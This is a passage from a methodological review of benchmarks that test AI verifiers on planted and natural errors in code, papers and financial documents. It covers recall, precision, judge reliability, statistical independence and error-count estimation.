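Separate rates are also easier to apply outside the benchmark than precision is, because precision depends on how common errors are. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 bugs and rejected 15 of the 114 correct modules, which gives a precision of 88%. If a company had 1,000 modules and only 50 contained bugs, the model would raise 50 correct alarms and about 125 false ones at the same error rates, which gives a precision of 29%.

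Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasoning affects both how many bugs it misses and how many correct modules it rejects. When Mahmud asked models for a verdict followed by a reason, the explanation contradicted the verdict in 15 responses. One model called a module correct, worked through its logic, and concluded that it was buggy. If only the verdict is scored, this counts as a missed bug. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, all 15 contradictions disappeared. GPT-4.1's share of correct modules rejected also fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its share of missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

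The answer key also needed checking. In six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy module had no fault in its logic and failed the test only because of how the simulation software handled timing or starting values. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models had apparently missed, so Mahmud removed the pairs from the main results.

Mahmud also found a questionable label among the remaining modules labeled correct. All 12 models rejected one module, which turned out to disagree with a table in its own specification. The module still passed its test, so the benchmark counts these reasonable objections as 12 of the 325 false rejections.

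### Right verdict, wrong reason

A verifier can flag a faulty document without finding the fault. Panda's accounting program identified the altered line in only 62.6% of the cases it flagged, probably because a sum that doesn't add up doesn't show which of its figures is wrong, as with the hospital's two admissions numbers.

Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections of buggy modules. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the model that wrote the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The judges found that 1,234 explanations (94%) identified the real defect. Another 50 described a defect that did not exist, and most of the rest were too vague to assess.

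Counting only reviews that identified the actual defect lowered detection rates slightly for strong reviewers and sharply for the weakest one. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1's detection rate fell from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one module that mishandled its reset signal, but they cited legal syntax as the defect and never mentioned the reset.

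The two AI judges in the audit agreed on 93% of the explanations. Most explanations were sound, however, so judges choosing labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 84% of the time. Both judges also rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person checked the 50 explanations that the judges had labelled false and agreed with 48 of those labels. A benchmark that relies on a single AI judge lacks these checks, and its scores may favour verifiers related to the judge.

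### Why the host is the unit for statistics

Song's experiment applied each of ten review methods three times to each of 30 artifacts, for 900 review sessions in total. Counting a method's 90 sessions as independent tests would exaggerate the evidence, because a model that misses an error in one run will often miss it in the next, and a confusing artifact may make several errors hard to find.

Correlation between findings can greatly widen the margin of error. Suppose a method is run three times on 30 artifacts with five planted errors each, and finds 27% of the errors. If all 450 chances to find an error are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If every run finds the same errors, there are only 150 independent observations, and the margin is about 7 points. If the method also finds either all five errors in an artifact or none, there are only 30, and the margin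 is about 16 points. The true margin will normally be between 4 and 16 points.

Researchers can analyse the results by host to estimate how much a difference between two methods depends on which hosts are in the corpus. Song averaged each method's scores for each host artifact over the available runs, then compared the methods across the 30 artifacts. Another approach is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 30 hosts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the errors and runs for each host together. It recalculates the difference between the two methods and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these differences provides the estimate.

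Repeated runs are still useful, because a single run can mislead. In Song's first run, reviewing in a fresh session had an F1 of 37.2%, against 25.7% for reviewing in the session that produced the work. A difference this large would be unlikely if the methods were equally good (p = 0.008). In the second and third runs, the fresh-session score fell to 25.0% and 23.7%. Averaged over the usable runs, fresh-session review scored 28.6% and same-session review 27.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26).

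Panda's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 has a firmer basis. The two models disagreed on 41 sets of accounts, all clean and each from a different company, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right every time. The altered accounts in the full benchmark are less independent, because the 1,942 sets come from the same 43 companies. Similarly, the 3,365 errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted are in only 74 papers. Running a verifier again on those papers would reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but only more papers would reduce the uncertainty about how it performs outside the corpus.

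## How well do current AI verifiers find planted errors?

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI verifier found 99% of the errors in a benchmark of economics papers with one known error each. The benchmark is built on CRED, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects. In early 2025, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models were finding five in six.

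The two economists, at the University of Zurich, needed a verifier for their own project. Between January and April 2026, they had AI systems generate 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and regulations around the world. Having people check them all would have cost too much, so the project depends on automated checking. The team therefore has an interest in a favourable result, although it also reports several ways the verifiers fall short.

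CRED is a codebook, a numbered and revisable list of the errors that such a paper could contain. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. It says it used US Census Bureau data that follow the same places over several years, and a regression that removes stable differences between places and shocks that hit all places at once. A good verifier should detect any of these claims that are false. The recall figures measure how well a verifier detects the errors that the codebook defines. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that the codebook's current version, 0.92, covers everything that can go wrong.

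By September 2026, 80 configurations had been tested. The one with 99% recall is called Codex 5.6 Sol, after OpenAI's coding tool and one of its models. Prices fell along with the number of missed errors. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest price of finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Groups of models were especially good value, even when most of the models in the group were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

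These prices are for recall alone, and a group of models can also produce more false alarms. Suppose three models each find half the errors and wrongly flag 10% of clean papers, all independently of one another. If one flag is enough, the group finds 87.5% of the errors but also flags 27% of the clean papers, which someone then has to read. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in AI audits of software. Repeated runs added false alarms roughly in proportion to the gain in recall, while pooling different families of models added more false alarms for the same gain.

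### False alarms, confidence and repeat runs

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision in a separate study, in which an expert judged whether the verifier's findings were right. The verifier was Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. This study therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the newer Codex 5.6 Sol, which had 99% recall, raises.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) also measured recall and precision in separate tests, using different papers. The recall test used 90 errors planted in 15 altered copies of five AI papers. For precision, the researchers themselves judged 316 verifier findings from 60 published papers.

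GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the model behind CRED's 99%, produced many false alarms in another setting. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) planted 65 defects in copies of its software, including a confusion of degrees with radians, and made 69 harmless changes as controls. Automatic checks stopped 18 defects, and the other 47 went to an AI reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 46 of these, 44 of them because of the planted defect. But it rejected 40 of the 69 harmless changes (58%) as well.

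The models that the astrophysics team tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 harmless changes. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, which is sensible if missing a defect is worse than doing an unnecessary review. Its high recall may slightly overstate its ability, because 11 of the planted errors came from objections that the pipeline's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work. The 58% figure doesn't apply to CRED, where the task and instructions are different, but it shows that near-perfect recall can come with a false-alarm rate that many users wouldn't accept.

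Users could tolerate some mistakes if the verifier's confidence scores showed where they were likely. Confidence scores are **calibrated** if they match how often the verifier is right, so that about 90% of the judgments it makes with 90% confidence are correct. With calibrated scores, a journal could skip human review of papers that the verifier was almost certain were sound. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated for this. So even if a verifier missed only ten errors in 1,000 papers, its user would have no good way to tell which ten papers to recheck.

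Running a verifier twice might help, depending on whether it misses the same errors each time. Two runs of a verifier with 90% recall would together find 99% of errors if its misses are independent, but only 90% if it always misses the same ones. CRED includes repeat runs for ten configurations to measure this variation, but these don't yet cover all the newest models.

### Several errors in one host

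The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors and found that recall declined.

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested verifiers on program code with larger numbers of errors. They took files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments language models process) from the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose security flaws that were feasible in each file and rewrote the code to include one, three, five or nine of them. The verifiers received a list of 25 types of flaw and had to name every type present, but they didn't have to locate the flaws.

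The table shows recall for two of the five models tested, on files in two programming languages.

| Flaws planted per file | Llama 3.3 70B, C | GPT-4o-mini, C | Llama 3.3 70B, Python | GPT-4o-mini, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 89.9% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 52.7% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 50.6% | 47.9% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 29.6% | 59.4% | 50.4% |

In C, recall fell by half or more when the number of flaws per file rose from one to nine. Llama named every flaw in 94% of the files with one flaw but in only 5% of the files with nine. Pushkar and colleagues attribute this to "count bias", a tendency to stop after reporting a few problems. The models still found more flaws when files contained more, with Llama averaging about 1.9 in files with three and about 4.2 in files with nine.

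Recall could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the verifiers. A file with nine different types of flaw has to include some less obvious ones, so the types of flaw changed along with the number. Qwen may also not have planted every flaw it was asked to. Pushkar and colleagues don't mention checking that all nine were present, and any missing flaws would lower the measured recall. A cleaner test would be to plant error A alone in one copy and errors A and B together in another, then compare how often the verifier finds A.

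The Python results don't fit the simple account either, because recall fell between one flaw and three but then rose. The data also show signs of problems. Every Python figure for a fifth model, Mistral Small 3.2, matches its C figure to four decimal places. Precision is at or near 100% in almost every condition, which is surprising because models choose from 25 types and the hosts are real code that presumably had some flaws already. The exact size of the decline is therefore doubtful. All five models are also much older than those at the top of CRED. But CRED's two-error test also suggests a decline with more recent models, so single-error scores probably overstate the share of errors a verifier would find in a document with several.

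### Errors in financial documents

Financial documents often contain several errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found 187 in a sample of 50 real documents, an average of 3.7 each. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has a similar density, with 4,123 errors in 973 documents. The documents are mostly in Chinese and date from after February 2025. GPT-4o wrote the errors, based on examples from finance experts, and screened them first. Five experts then checked those that remained.

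The errors belong to three groups. General errors, such as a date of 30 February, need no special training to spot. Domain errors, such as confusing a company's price-to-earnings ratio with its price-to-book ratio, require financial knowledge to spot. Reasoning errors can be found only by connecting different parts of a document, such as text that gives passenger growth as 10.9% and a later table that gives 5.7%. A finding counts only if the verifier quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

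GPT-4o had the best overall F1 of the models tested, at 48.3%, against 63.6% for human readers. The separate figures give a different impression:

| Error group | GPT-4o recall | Human recall | GPT-4o precision | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 78.8% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 83.3% |
| Domain | 52.4% | 44.7% | 43.2% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning | 57.4% | 44.0% | 28.4% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the human readers in every group, but its F1 was lower because most of its findings didn't match the record. Some of the unmatched findings may have been natural errors already in the documents, but these probably explain only a small part of its low precision. The human readers would presumably have noticed some natural errors too, and more than 80% of their findings matched the record.

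F1 fell from 40.2% to 16.7% as document length increased from about 2,500 words to about 50,000, so a verifier that does well on a short report may do much worse on a share prospectus. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Contradictions in AI papers

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to ordinary peer review. AI systems review papers that contain a planted contradiction, and the benchmark measures whether their reviews mention it. It uses 1,164 altered copies of 257 conference papers, with one contradiction in each copy.

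The team first had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of these were central claims in the abstract and others were minor details. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a graph linking its claims, evidence, methods and experimental details. A main claim has distance 0, evidence directly linked to it has distance 1, and anything linked only to that evidence has distance 2. For each paper, the team planted one contradiction at every available distance, up to a maximum of eight. Contradictions further from a main claim count as less severe.

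The AI systems detected a smaller share of the more distant contradictions, which Teo and colleagues take as support for their severity scale. But distance may partly measure how much evidence of the contradiction remains in the paper. Authors usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so contradicting one leaves several passages that conflict with the altered text. An experimental setting may appear only twice, which leaves just one conflicting passage.

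OpenAI's o3 decided whether each review had identified the contradiction. In a trial on unaltered papers, it correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time. But it recognized only 86.8% of the cases in which the team's own review system had found the contradiction. If it does about as well on other reviews, a system that found every contradiction would score about 87%.

Clumsy editing could instead raise scores by making the contradictions easier to spot. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

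### Why scores from different corpora can't be ranked

Ranking verifiers by score would combine differences between the verifiers with differences between the tests, as the table shows. CRED's 99% is far above the 39.1% that GPT-5 scored on FLAWS, Xi and colleagues' corpus of altered machine-learning papers. But GPT-5 is an older model, and FLAWS excludes errors that the planting models could find themselves.

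| Benchmark | Host | Errors per host | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED, main test | Economics paper | 1 | Detect an error defined in the codebook |
| FLAWS | Machine-learning paper | 1 | Include the altered passage among ten guesses |
| *Beyond Single Bugs* | Code file | 1 to 9 | Name the types of flaw, but not their locations |
| FinED-Bench | Financial document | 4.2 on average | Quote the faulty sentence and name the error type |
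| *Beyond Imitation* | AI conference paper | 1 | Mention the contradiction in a review |

The same verifier could score very differently on these tests. A model that finds a contradictory sentence in a financial report but gives the wrong error type fails on FinED-Bench. On *Beyond Single Bugs*, naming the right type is enough, even if the model based its answer on the wrong line.

Recall also depends on how readily a verifier reports a problem, as with the models that flagged every set of accounts in Panda's test. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested verifiers on scientific code and found that even rewording the instructions to name a different deliverable changed the balance between recall and false alarms.

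Testing whether economics papers are easier to check than machine-learning papers would require running the same verifiers, with the same settings and scoring rules, on both corpora. The result would still depend on which errors the seeders chose for each.

### When scores approach 100%

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best methods score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. On a test with 200 errors, a verifier with 99% recall misses two, so a perfect verifier would beat it by only two errors, and chance could easily produce that difference between runs. A small test also leaves recall uncertain. A verifier that finds 99 out of 100 errors could plausibly have a true recall as low as 95%.

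When scores are close to 100%, even two invalid entries among the 200 can reverse a ranking. A verifier that correctly ignores them scores 99%, while one that flags everything suspicious scores 100%. Benchmark builders can make verifiers somewhat easier to tell apart by planting harder errors or several per host, and by comparing false-alarm rates among verifiers with similar recall.

A high score also applies only to the types of error in the test. For example, one check in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* was a program that traced each number in a scientific report back to its source. It flagged every planted inconsistency between the report, the results file and the log of the computation, so a corpus with only inconsistencies would have given it 100% recall. But the program couldn't detect a made-up result that was the same in all three places. An AI model flagged 23 of 25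 such fabrications, and a later check found that it had correctly identified the fault in 21.

CRED has the same limitation. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect the codebook to grow, much as the International Classification of Diseases has gone through ten revisions. If a later version adds types of error that are harder to detect, recall could fall even though the verifiers are no worse. Reports therefore need to give the codebook version with the scores.

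Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the economist Alexis Akira Toda asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a tool called Refine to check four published papers in economic theory. Each paper contained a natural error that he had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a real error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the models may have seen some of the corrections in training. Still, the result is far from CRED's 99%, and it's unclear from CRED's score how much of the gap comes from checking theory papers instead of policy evaluations and how much from the errors being natural instead of planted.

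## Are planted errors as hard to find as real ones?

Suppose verifier A finds 90% of the errors planted in a set of hospital reports and verifier B finds 80%. On the natural errors in similar reports, A finds 60% and B finds 45%. The planted errors are much easier to find, but a hospital that chose a verifier by its benchmark score would still pick the better one. If A instead found 80% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, while B found 60% and 80%, the two sets would be equally hard on average, but the hospital would pick the worse verifier.

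Whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and whether they rank verifiers in the same order therefore need separate tests. The hospital needs the difficulty to match only if it wants to predict how many errors a verifier will miss or estimate how many remain in a report.

### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Software testers began studying this question long before AI verifiers existed. They usually evaluate a test suite, a set of checks that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. They often plant errors by creating mutants, copies of the program that each have one small change made by a rule.

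In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche asked whether mutants were as hard to detect as real faults. They used eight C programs. One, from the European Space Agency, had several dozen real faults, and the other seven had faults that earlier researchers had planted by hand. The team made mutants by changing constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, then drew thousands of random test suites from each program's pool of tests.

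On the space agency's program, the test suites detected similar shares of mutants and real faults. The hand-planted faults in the other programs were harder to detect than mutants, probably because the people who planted them kept only faults that few tests exposed. The evidence that mutants are about as hard to detect as real faults therefore comes from a single program.

Just, Jalali and colleagues came closer to addressing the ranking question in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). Using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs, they found that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also exposed additional mutants. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new mutation rules, and the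 remaining 17% had no corresponding mutants.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) challenged the correlation. A suite of 500 tests will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than a suite of 50, simply because it is larger. Among suites of the same size, the correlations were weak. The suites with the highest mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size, so mutants were of some use for ranking suites, though less than earlier results had suggested.

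AI verifiers raise a similar problem, but the confounding factor is how readily they report errors rather than size. A verifier that flags everything will find all the planted errors and all the natural ones. Recall on the two sets can therefore be correlated across verifiers even if the planted errors don't measure skill.

Another reason not to apply the older results directly is that a test suite runs a program, while an AI reviewer often only reads it. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" may affect one input in a million, which makes the fault hard to trigger by running the code but not necessarily hard to see by reading it. Real faults also tend to be larger. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce found in *Mutations: How Close Are They to Real Faults?* (2014) that a typical real fault involves three or four tokens of code and rarely matches a single mutation rule.

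### Natural and planted bugs in the same chip designs

Mahmud's benchmark of chip-design code offers the most direct comparison for AI reviewers. It includes 42 designs that each have a correct module, a version with a natural bug written by an AI code generator, and a version with a bug planted by a program using one mutation rule. The rules include swapping an operator, flipping an equality test and changing a number by one. Because each design has both kinds of bug, differences between designs can't explain the result.

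Twelve AI models reviewed the modules, which gave 504 reviews for each kind of bug. The models missed natural bugs in 28 reviews (5.6%) and planted ones in nine (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed fewer planted bugs than natural ones. Of the other two, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no natural ones.

The models also reviewed the 42 correct modules in both halves of the experiment. They rejected 22.0% of them in the half with natural bugs and 20.6% in the half with planted bugs. Because the models were about equally likely to reject correct code in both halves, the planted bugs do seem to have been easier to find.

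The size of the difference in difficulty is less certain. Mahmud reports that a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if planted and natural bugs were equally hard to find. But that calculation treats the 504 pairs of reviews as independent, even though all 12 models read the same 42 natural bugs. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine of these, and no other model missed more than three. The other models' 19 misses could all have come from as few as three designs.

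Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible piece of text, whereas a natural bug from an AI code generator is embedded in code written to look right. This is plausible but untested. The miss rate also varied by type of planted bug. On the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5.0% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional, close to the rate for natural bugs, and none of those that swapped logical operators. A corpus made only of conditional swaps might have shown no gap between planted and natural bugs.

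The natural bugs came from versions of one model family, Qwen2.5-Coder, and the modules were at most 134 lines long. Human engineers' mistakes may be easier or harder to find than these models' bugs.

### Six bugs that were not bugs

Natural errors can also be mislabeled, which can make them look harder to find than they are. Mahmud's matched comparison excludes the six pairs mentioned earlier in which the supposedly buggy module had no fault in its logic.

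In three of the six, an instruction in the module delayed its output in simulation until it was too late for the test program. The other three failed because of how the simulator handled the start of a run. One of these only copied its input to its output, but the simulator did not trigger the copy at time zero, so two of 100 checks failed. All 12 models judged this module correct, and all 12 answers were scored as missed bugs under the original answer key.

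The three delay cases all came from a fine-tuned code generator, and they also made most of the models seem to miss 30% to 50% of that generator's bugs. After Mahmud removed the three cases, nine of the 12 models missed none of the generator's remaining bugs.

Two of the six designs also had planted counterparts. Keeping them in the matched comparison could have added up to 24 supposed misses to the 28 real ones and more than doubled the apparent gap between natural and planted bugs. Such a comparison therefore requires auditing the natural errors as well as the planted ones.

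### Errors that look real

AI models can plant errors that look more like a programmer's mistakes than the errors from mutation rules do. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can repair bugs without rewriting correct code. In an early pilot with bugs like those that mutation rules produce, leading models scored at least 90% both on passing the tests and on limiting their edits to what was needed. The benchmark therefore uses bugs that AI models planted, working from the description of each programming task.

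To test whether the results were specific to planted bugs, the team compared its benchmark with another, DebugBench, in two ways. In one, experts with more than five years of Python experience judged whether the bugs in 100 programs from each benchmark were natural or planted by an AI model. They were right 55.0% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, so the team concluded it had no evidence that experts could reliably tell its bugs from natural ones.

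But *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also used planted bugs, which GPT-4 added to correct solutions from the programming site LeetCode. The right answer was therefore "planted" for all 200 programs. The experts' answers suggest that bugs planted by newer models look much like those planted by GPT-4, but they provide no evidence about natural bugs.

The other check, in which three models repaired 40 DebugBench programs, has the same limitation. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests most often (90.0%) but had the lowest precision (the share of edits counted as necessary), at 61.9%, compared with 78.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had also edited far more than necessary on the team's own bugs, so the over-editing is not specific to one seeding procedure. Whether it extends to natural bugs has not been tested.

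Even with natural bugs in the comparison, a score near 50% would be hard to interpret. The experts saw the task and the program but were not told where the bug was. Anyone who failed to find it could only guess where it came from, so well-hidden bugs would also push the score towards chance.

Tian and colleagues checked realism by showing GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet pairs of bugs of the same type and asking which was more likely to occur in practice. One bug in each pair came from DebugBench and the other from QuixBugs, a collection based on a programming contest that they treat as real-world bugs. GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time and Claude 53.1%. Planted bugs can't be more realistic than real ones, so the models were presumably judging how typical a bug looked. GPT-4 had also planted the DebugBench bugs it was judging.

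Some evidence suggests that realistic planted bugs are harder than unrealistic ones. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had an AI agent plant bugs in software that trains machine-learning models. An AI judge rated nearly half the bugs 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism, and a human expert found 27 of 30 randomly chosen ones plausible. The team examined some models' repairs bug by bug, and all of those models did worst on the bugs rated 4 or 5.

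Many of these highly rated bugs were poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many of the negative examples in the training data. A reader can't tell from the code alone that such a choice is a mistake, because it might work well on other data. The judge may have rated some bugs highly because they were subtle, which would partly explain the link between realism and difficulty. The study also measured repair, and a model can find a bug without fixing it.

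Wu and colleagues also compared their tasks with eight public coding benchmarks, using a complexity index based on the size of the software, the links between its files and the size of the change required. As they planted more bugs, the index rose and success rates fell, following roughly the same line as on the public benchmarks. But some of those benchmarks ask models to write software from scratch, so the match mostly indicates that larger changes are harder to make. It doesn't establish that a planted bug is as hard as a natural bug of the same size.

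### Why a realistic error can still be too easy

Planted errors can be too easy to find as a group, even when each one is the kind of mistake an author would make. Authors and reviewers remove many errors before anyone else sees a document, and they are most likely to catch the easiest ones. Planting errors in a finished document reintroduces easy errors of the kind that checking had removed.

Suppose hospital staff make 100 errors while drafting reports, 60 of them easy to spot and 40 hard. Their own checks remove 90% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, leaving six easy and 30 hard. A seeder who copies the staff's habits perfectly then plants errors in the original 60:40 ratio. If a verifier finds 95% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, its recall is 77% on the planted errors but only about 58% on the remaining natural ones. An expert shown one planted error and one natural error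 could not tell which was which, because the two sets differ only in their proportions of easy and hard errors.

Builders can reduce this gap by putting planted errors through the same checks that natural errors have survived. They could plant errors in a draft, have the staff review it as usual, and test the verifier on the errors the staff miss. The filters in FLAWS have a similar effect because they discarded errors that the planting model could find, but they may overcorrect, since a model checks a paper differently than its authors do.

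*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) compared four tools for seeding software faults and found that planted faults whose code looked like a real fault did not necessarily behave like one when the tests ran.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had AI models write new versions of two human-written reading datasets, one about negation and the other about quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines and cost far less, but they were easier for AI models than the human-written ones. Although these were reading questions rather than planted errors, the result is a reason to measure difficulty directly, even when every item has passed a validity check.

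### Comparisons that depend on how people found the natural errors

A benchmark of natural errors includes only errors that people have already found, so they may be easier to find than those a verifier would encounter in practice.

An early AI example is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques of code and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as a reviewer would. The team used such bugs for training and evaluation, and also evaluated critiques on natural bugs that human reviewers had previously noticed in ChatGPT's code. On the natural bugs, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

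This was encouraging evidence that training on planted bugs could help with natural ones. But the natural bugs included none that the earlier reviewers had overlooked, so the study could not show how planted bugs compare with overlooked ones. Mahmud's natural bugs were not selected this way, because automated tests exposed them and no reader had to notice them.

Real errors can also be easier than planted ones because their corrections are public. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), Garg, Khan and colleagues had AI models repair security flaws in software and tested each repair. The models repaired real flaws more successfully than artificial ones, the opposite direction from Mahmud's experiment. They may have learned from published fixes for the real flaws, though the artificial ones may just have been harder to repair.

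These results don't support a general correction, such as subtracting ten points from every score on planted errors. Even whether planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones depends on how the seeder chose the planted errors and how people found the natural ones.

### Whether the verifiers keep their order

Mahmud's matched comparison can also test ranking. The table shows how many of the 42 bugs each model missed and how accurate its verdicts were across both buggy and correct modules.

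| Model | Natural bugs missed | Planted bugs missed | Accuracy, natural set | Accuracy, planted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 0 | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
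| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 70.2% | 71.4% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both accuracy columns, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). This agreement comes largely from the correct modules that the two sets share. Those modules account for half the verdicts behind each accuracy figure, and most of the models' mistakes were rejections of them.

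For missed bugs alone, the rank correlation is only 0.20. Llama is clearly the worst on both sets, but o4-mini is tied for second-worst on natural bugs and tied for best on planted ones. Most models missed so few bugs that one or two different verdicts would change their positions, so this doesn't prove that ranking reviewers on planted bugs gives the wrong order.

Changing a benchmark's difficulty doesn't always change how models rank on it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* started with 7,589 programs and removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. The share of bugs each model fixed fell by four to seven percentage points, but the nine models stayed in the same order on this measure, on precision and on the share of programs that passed their tests. Some of this stability is to be expected, because the remaining programs make up three-quarters of the full set.

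Rankings were less stable when Wu and colleagues planted different numbers of bugs in 22 machine-learning projects. With one bug per project, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 projects and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 20. With ten bugs, Opus repaired three and Sonnet seven. Chance could explain some of this reversal, but Opus often restored a project's performance while leaving some of the bugs in place, which lowers its score only when a project has several bugs. If projects usually contain just one naturally occurring bug, the ten-bug test could favour the wrong model.

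Neither study compares how verifiers rank on planted errors with how they rank on natural ones. For verifiers of similar ability, that comparison would take far more errors than Mahmud's 42 of each kind. If two verifiers have recall of 90% and 85% and their misses are unrelated, a test needs about 700 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A seeder can plant 700 errors fairly easily, but the comparison also needs about 700 natural ones, and SPOT, the collection of errors from published corrections and retractions, has 91.

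## Can planted errors show how many real errors remain?

A hospital that has checked its reports may want to know how many errors remain. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed a method for estimating this number in computer programs. It assumes that a tester finds the same share of the natural errors as of the planted ones.

Suppose a seeder plants 50 errors in the hospital's reports. A verifier finds 40 of them (80%), along with 24 natural errors that the staff confirm. If it also found 80% of the natural errors, there were 24 / 0.8 = 30 to begin with, and six remain.

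In general, let S be the number of planted errors, s the number of those that the verifier finds, n the number of natural errors it finds, and N the unknown number of natural errors. The assumption and the estimates that follow from it are:

- assumption: n / N ≈ s / S
- natural errors in total: N ≈ nS / s
- natural errors remaining: N − n ≈ n(S − s) / s

### Tagged fish and two proofreaders

Biologists count animals in much the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch 50 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 64 fish, of which 40 have tags. If tagged and untagged fish are equally easy to catch, the lake holds about 64 × 50 / 40 = 80 fish.

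The numbers match the hospital example, where the verifier found 64 errors, 40 of them planted. The only difference is that a seeder adds errors instead of tagging existing ones, so we have to subtract the 50 planted errors from the total of 80, which leaves 30 real errors. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, points out that the two procedures are statistically identical if every error is equally easy to find.

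A second reader can do the tagging, which makes planting unnecessary. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considered two people who read the same proofs independently. One notices A misprints, the other notices B, and C misprints appear on both lists. If there are M misprints and the readers notice any given one with probabilities p and q, then A ≈ pM, B ≈ qM and C ≈ pqM. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both probabilities:

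- misprints in total: M ≈ AB / C
- misprints that neither reader noticed: (A − C)(B − C) / C

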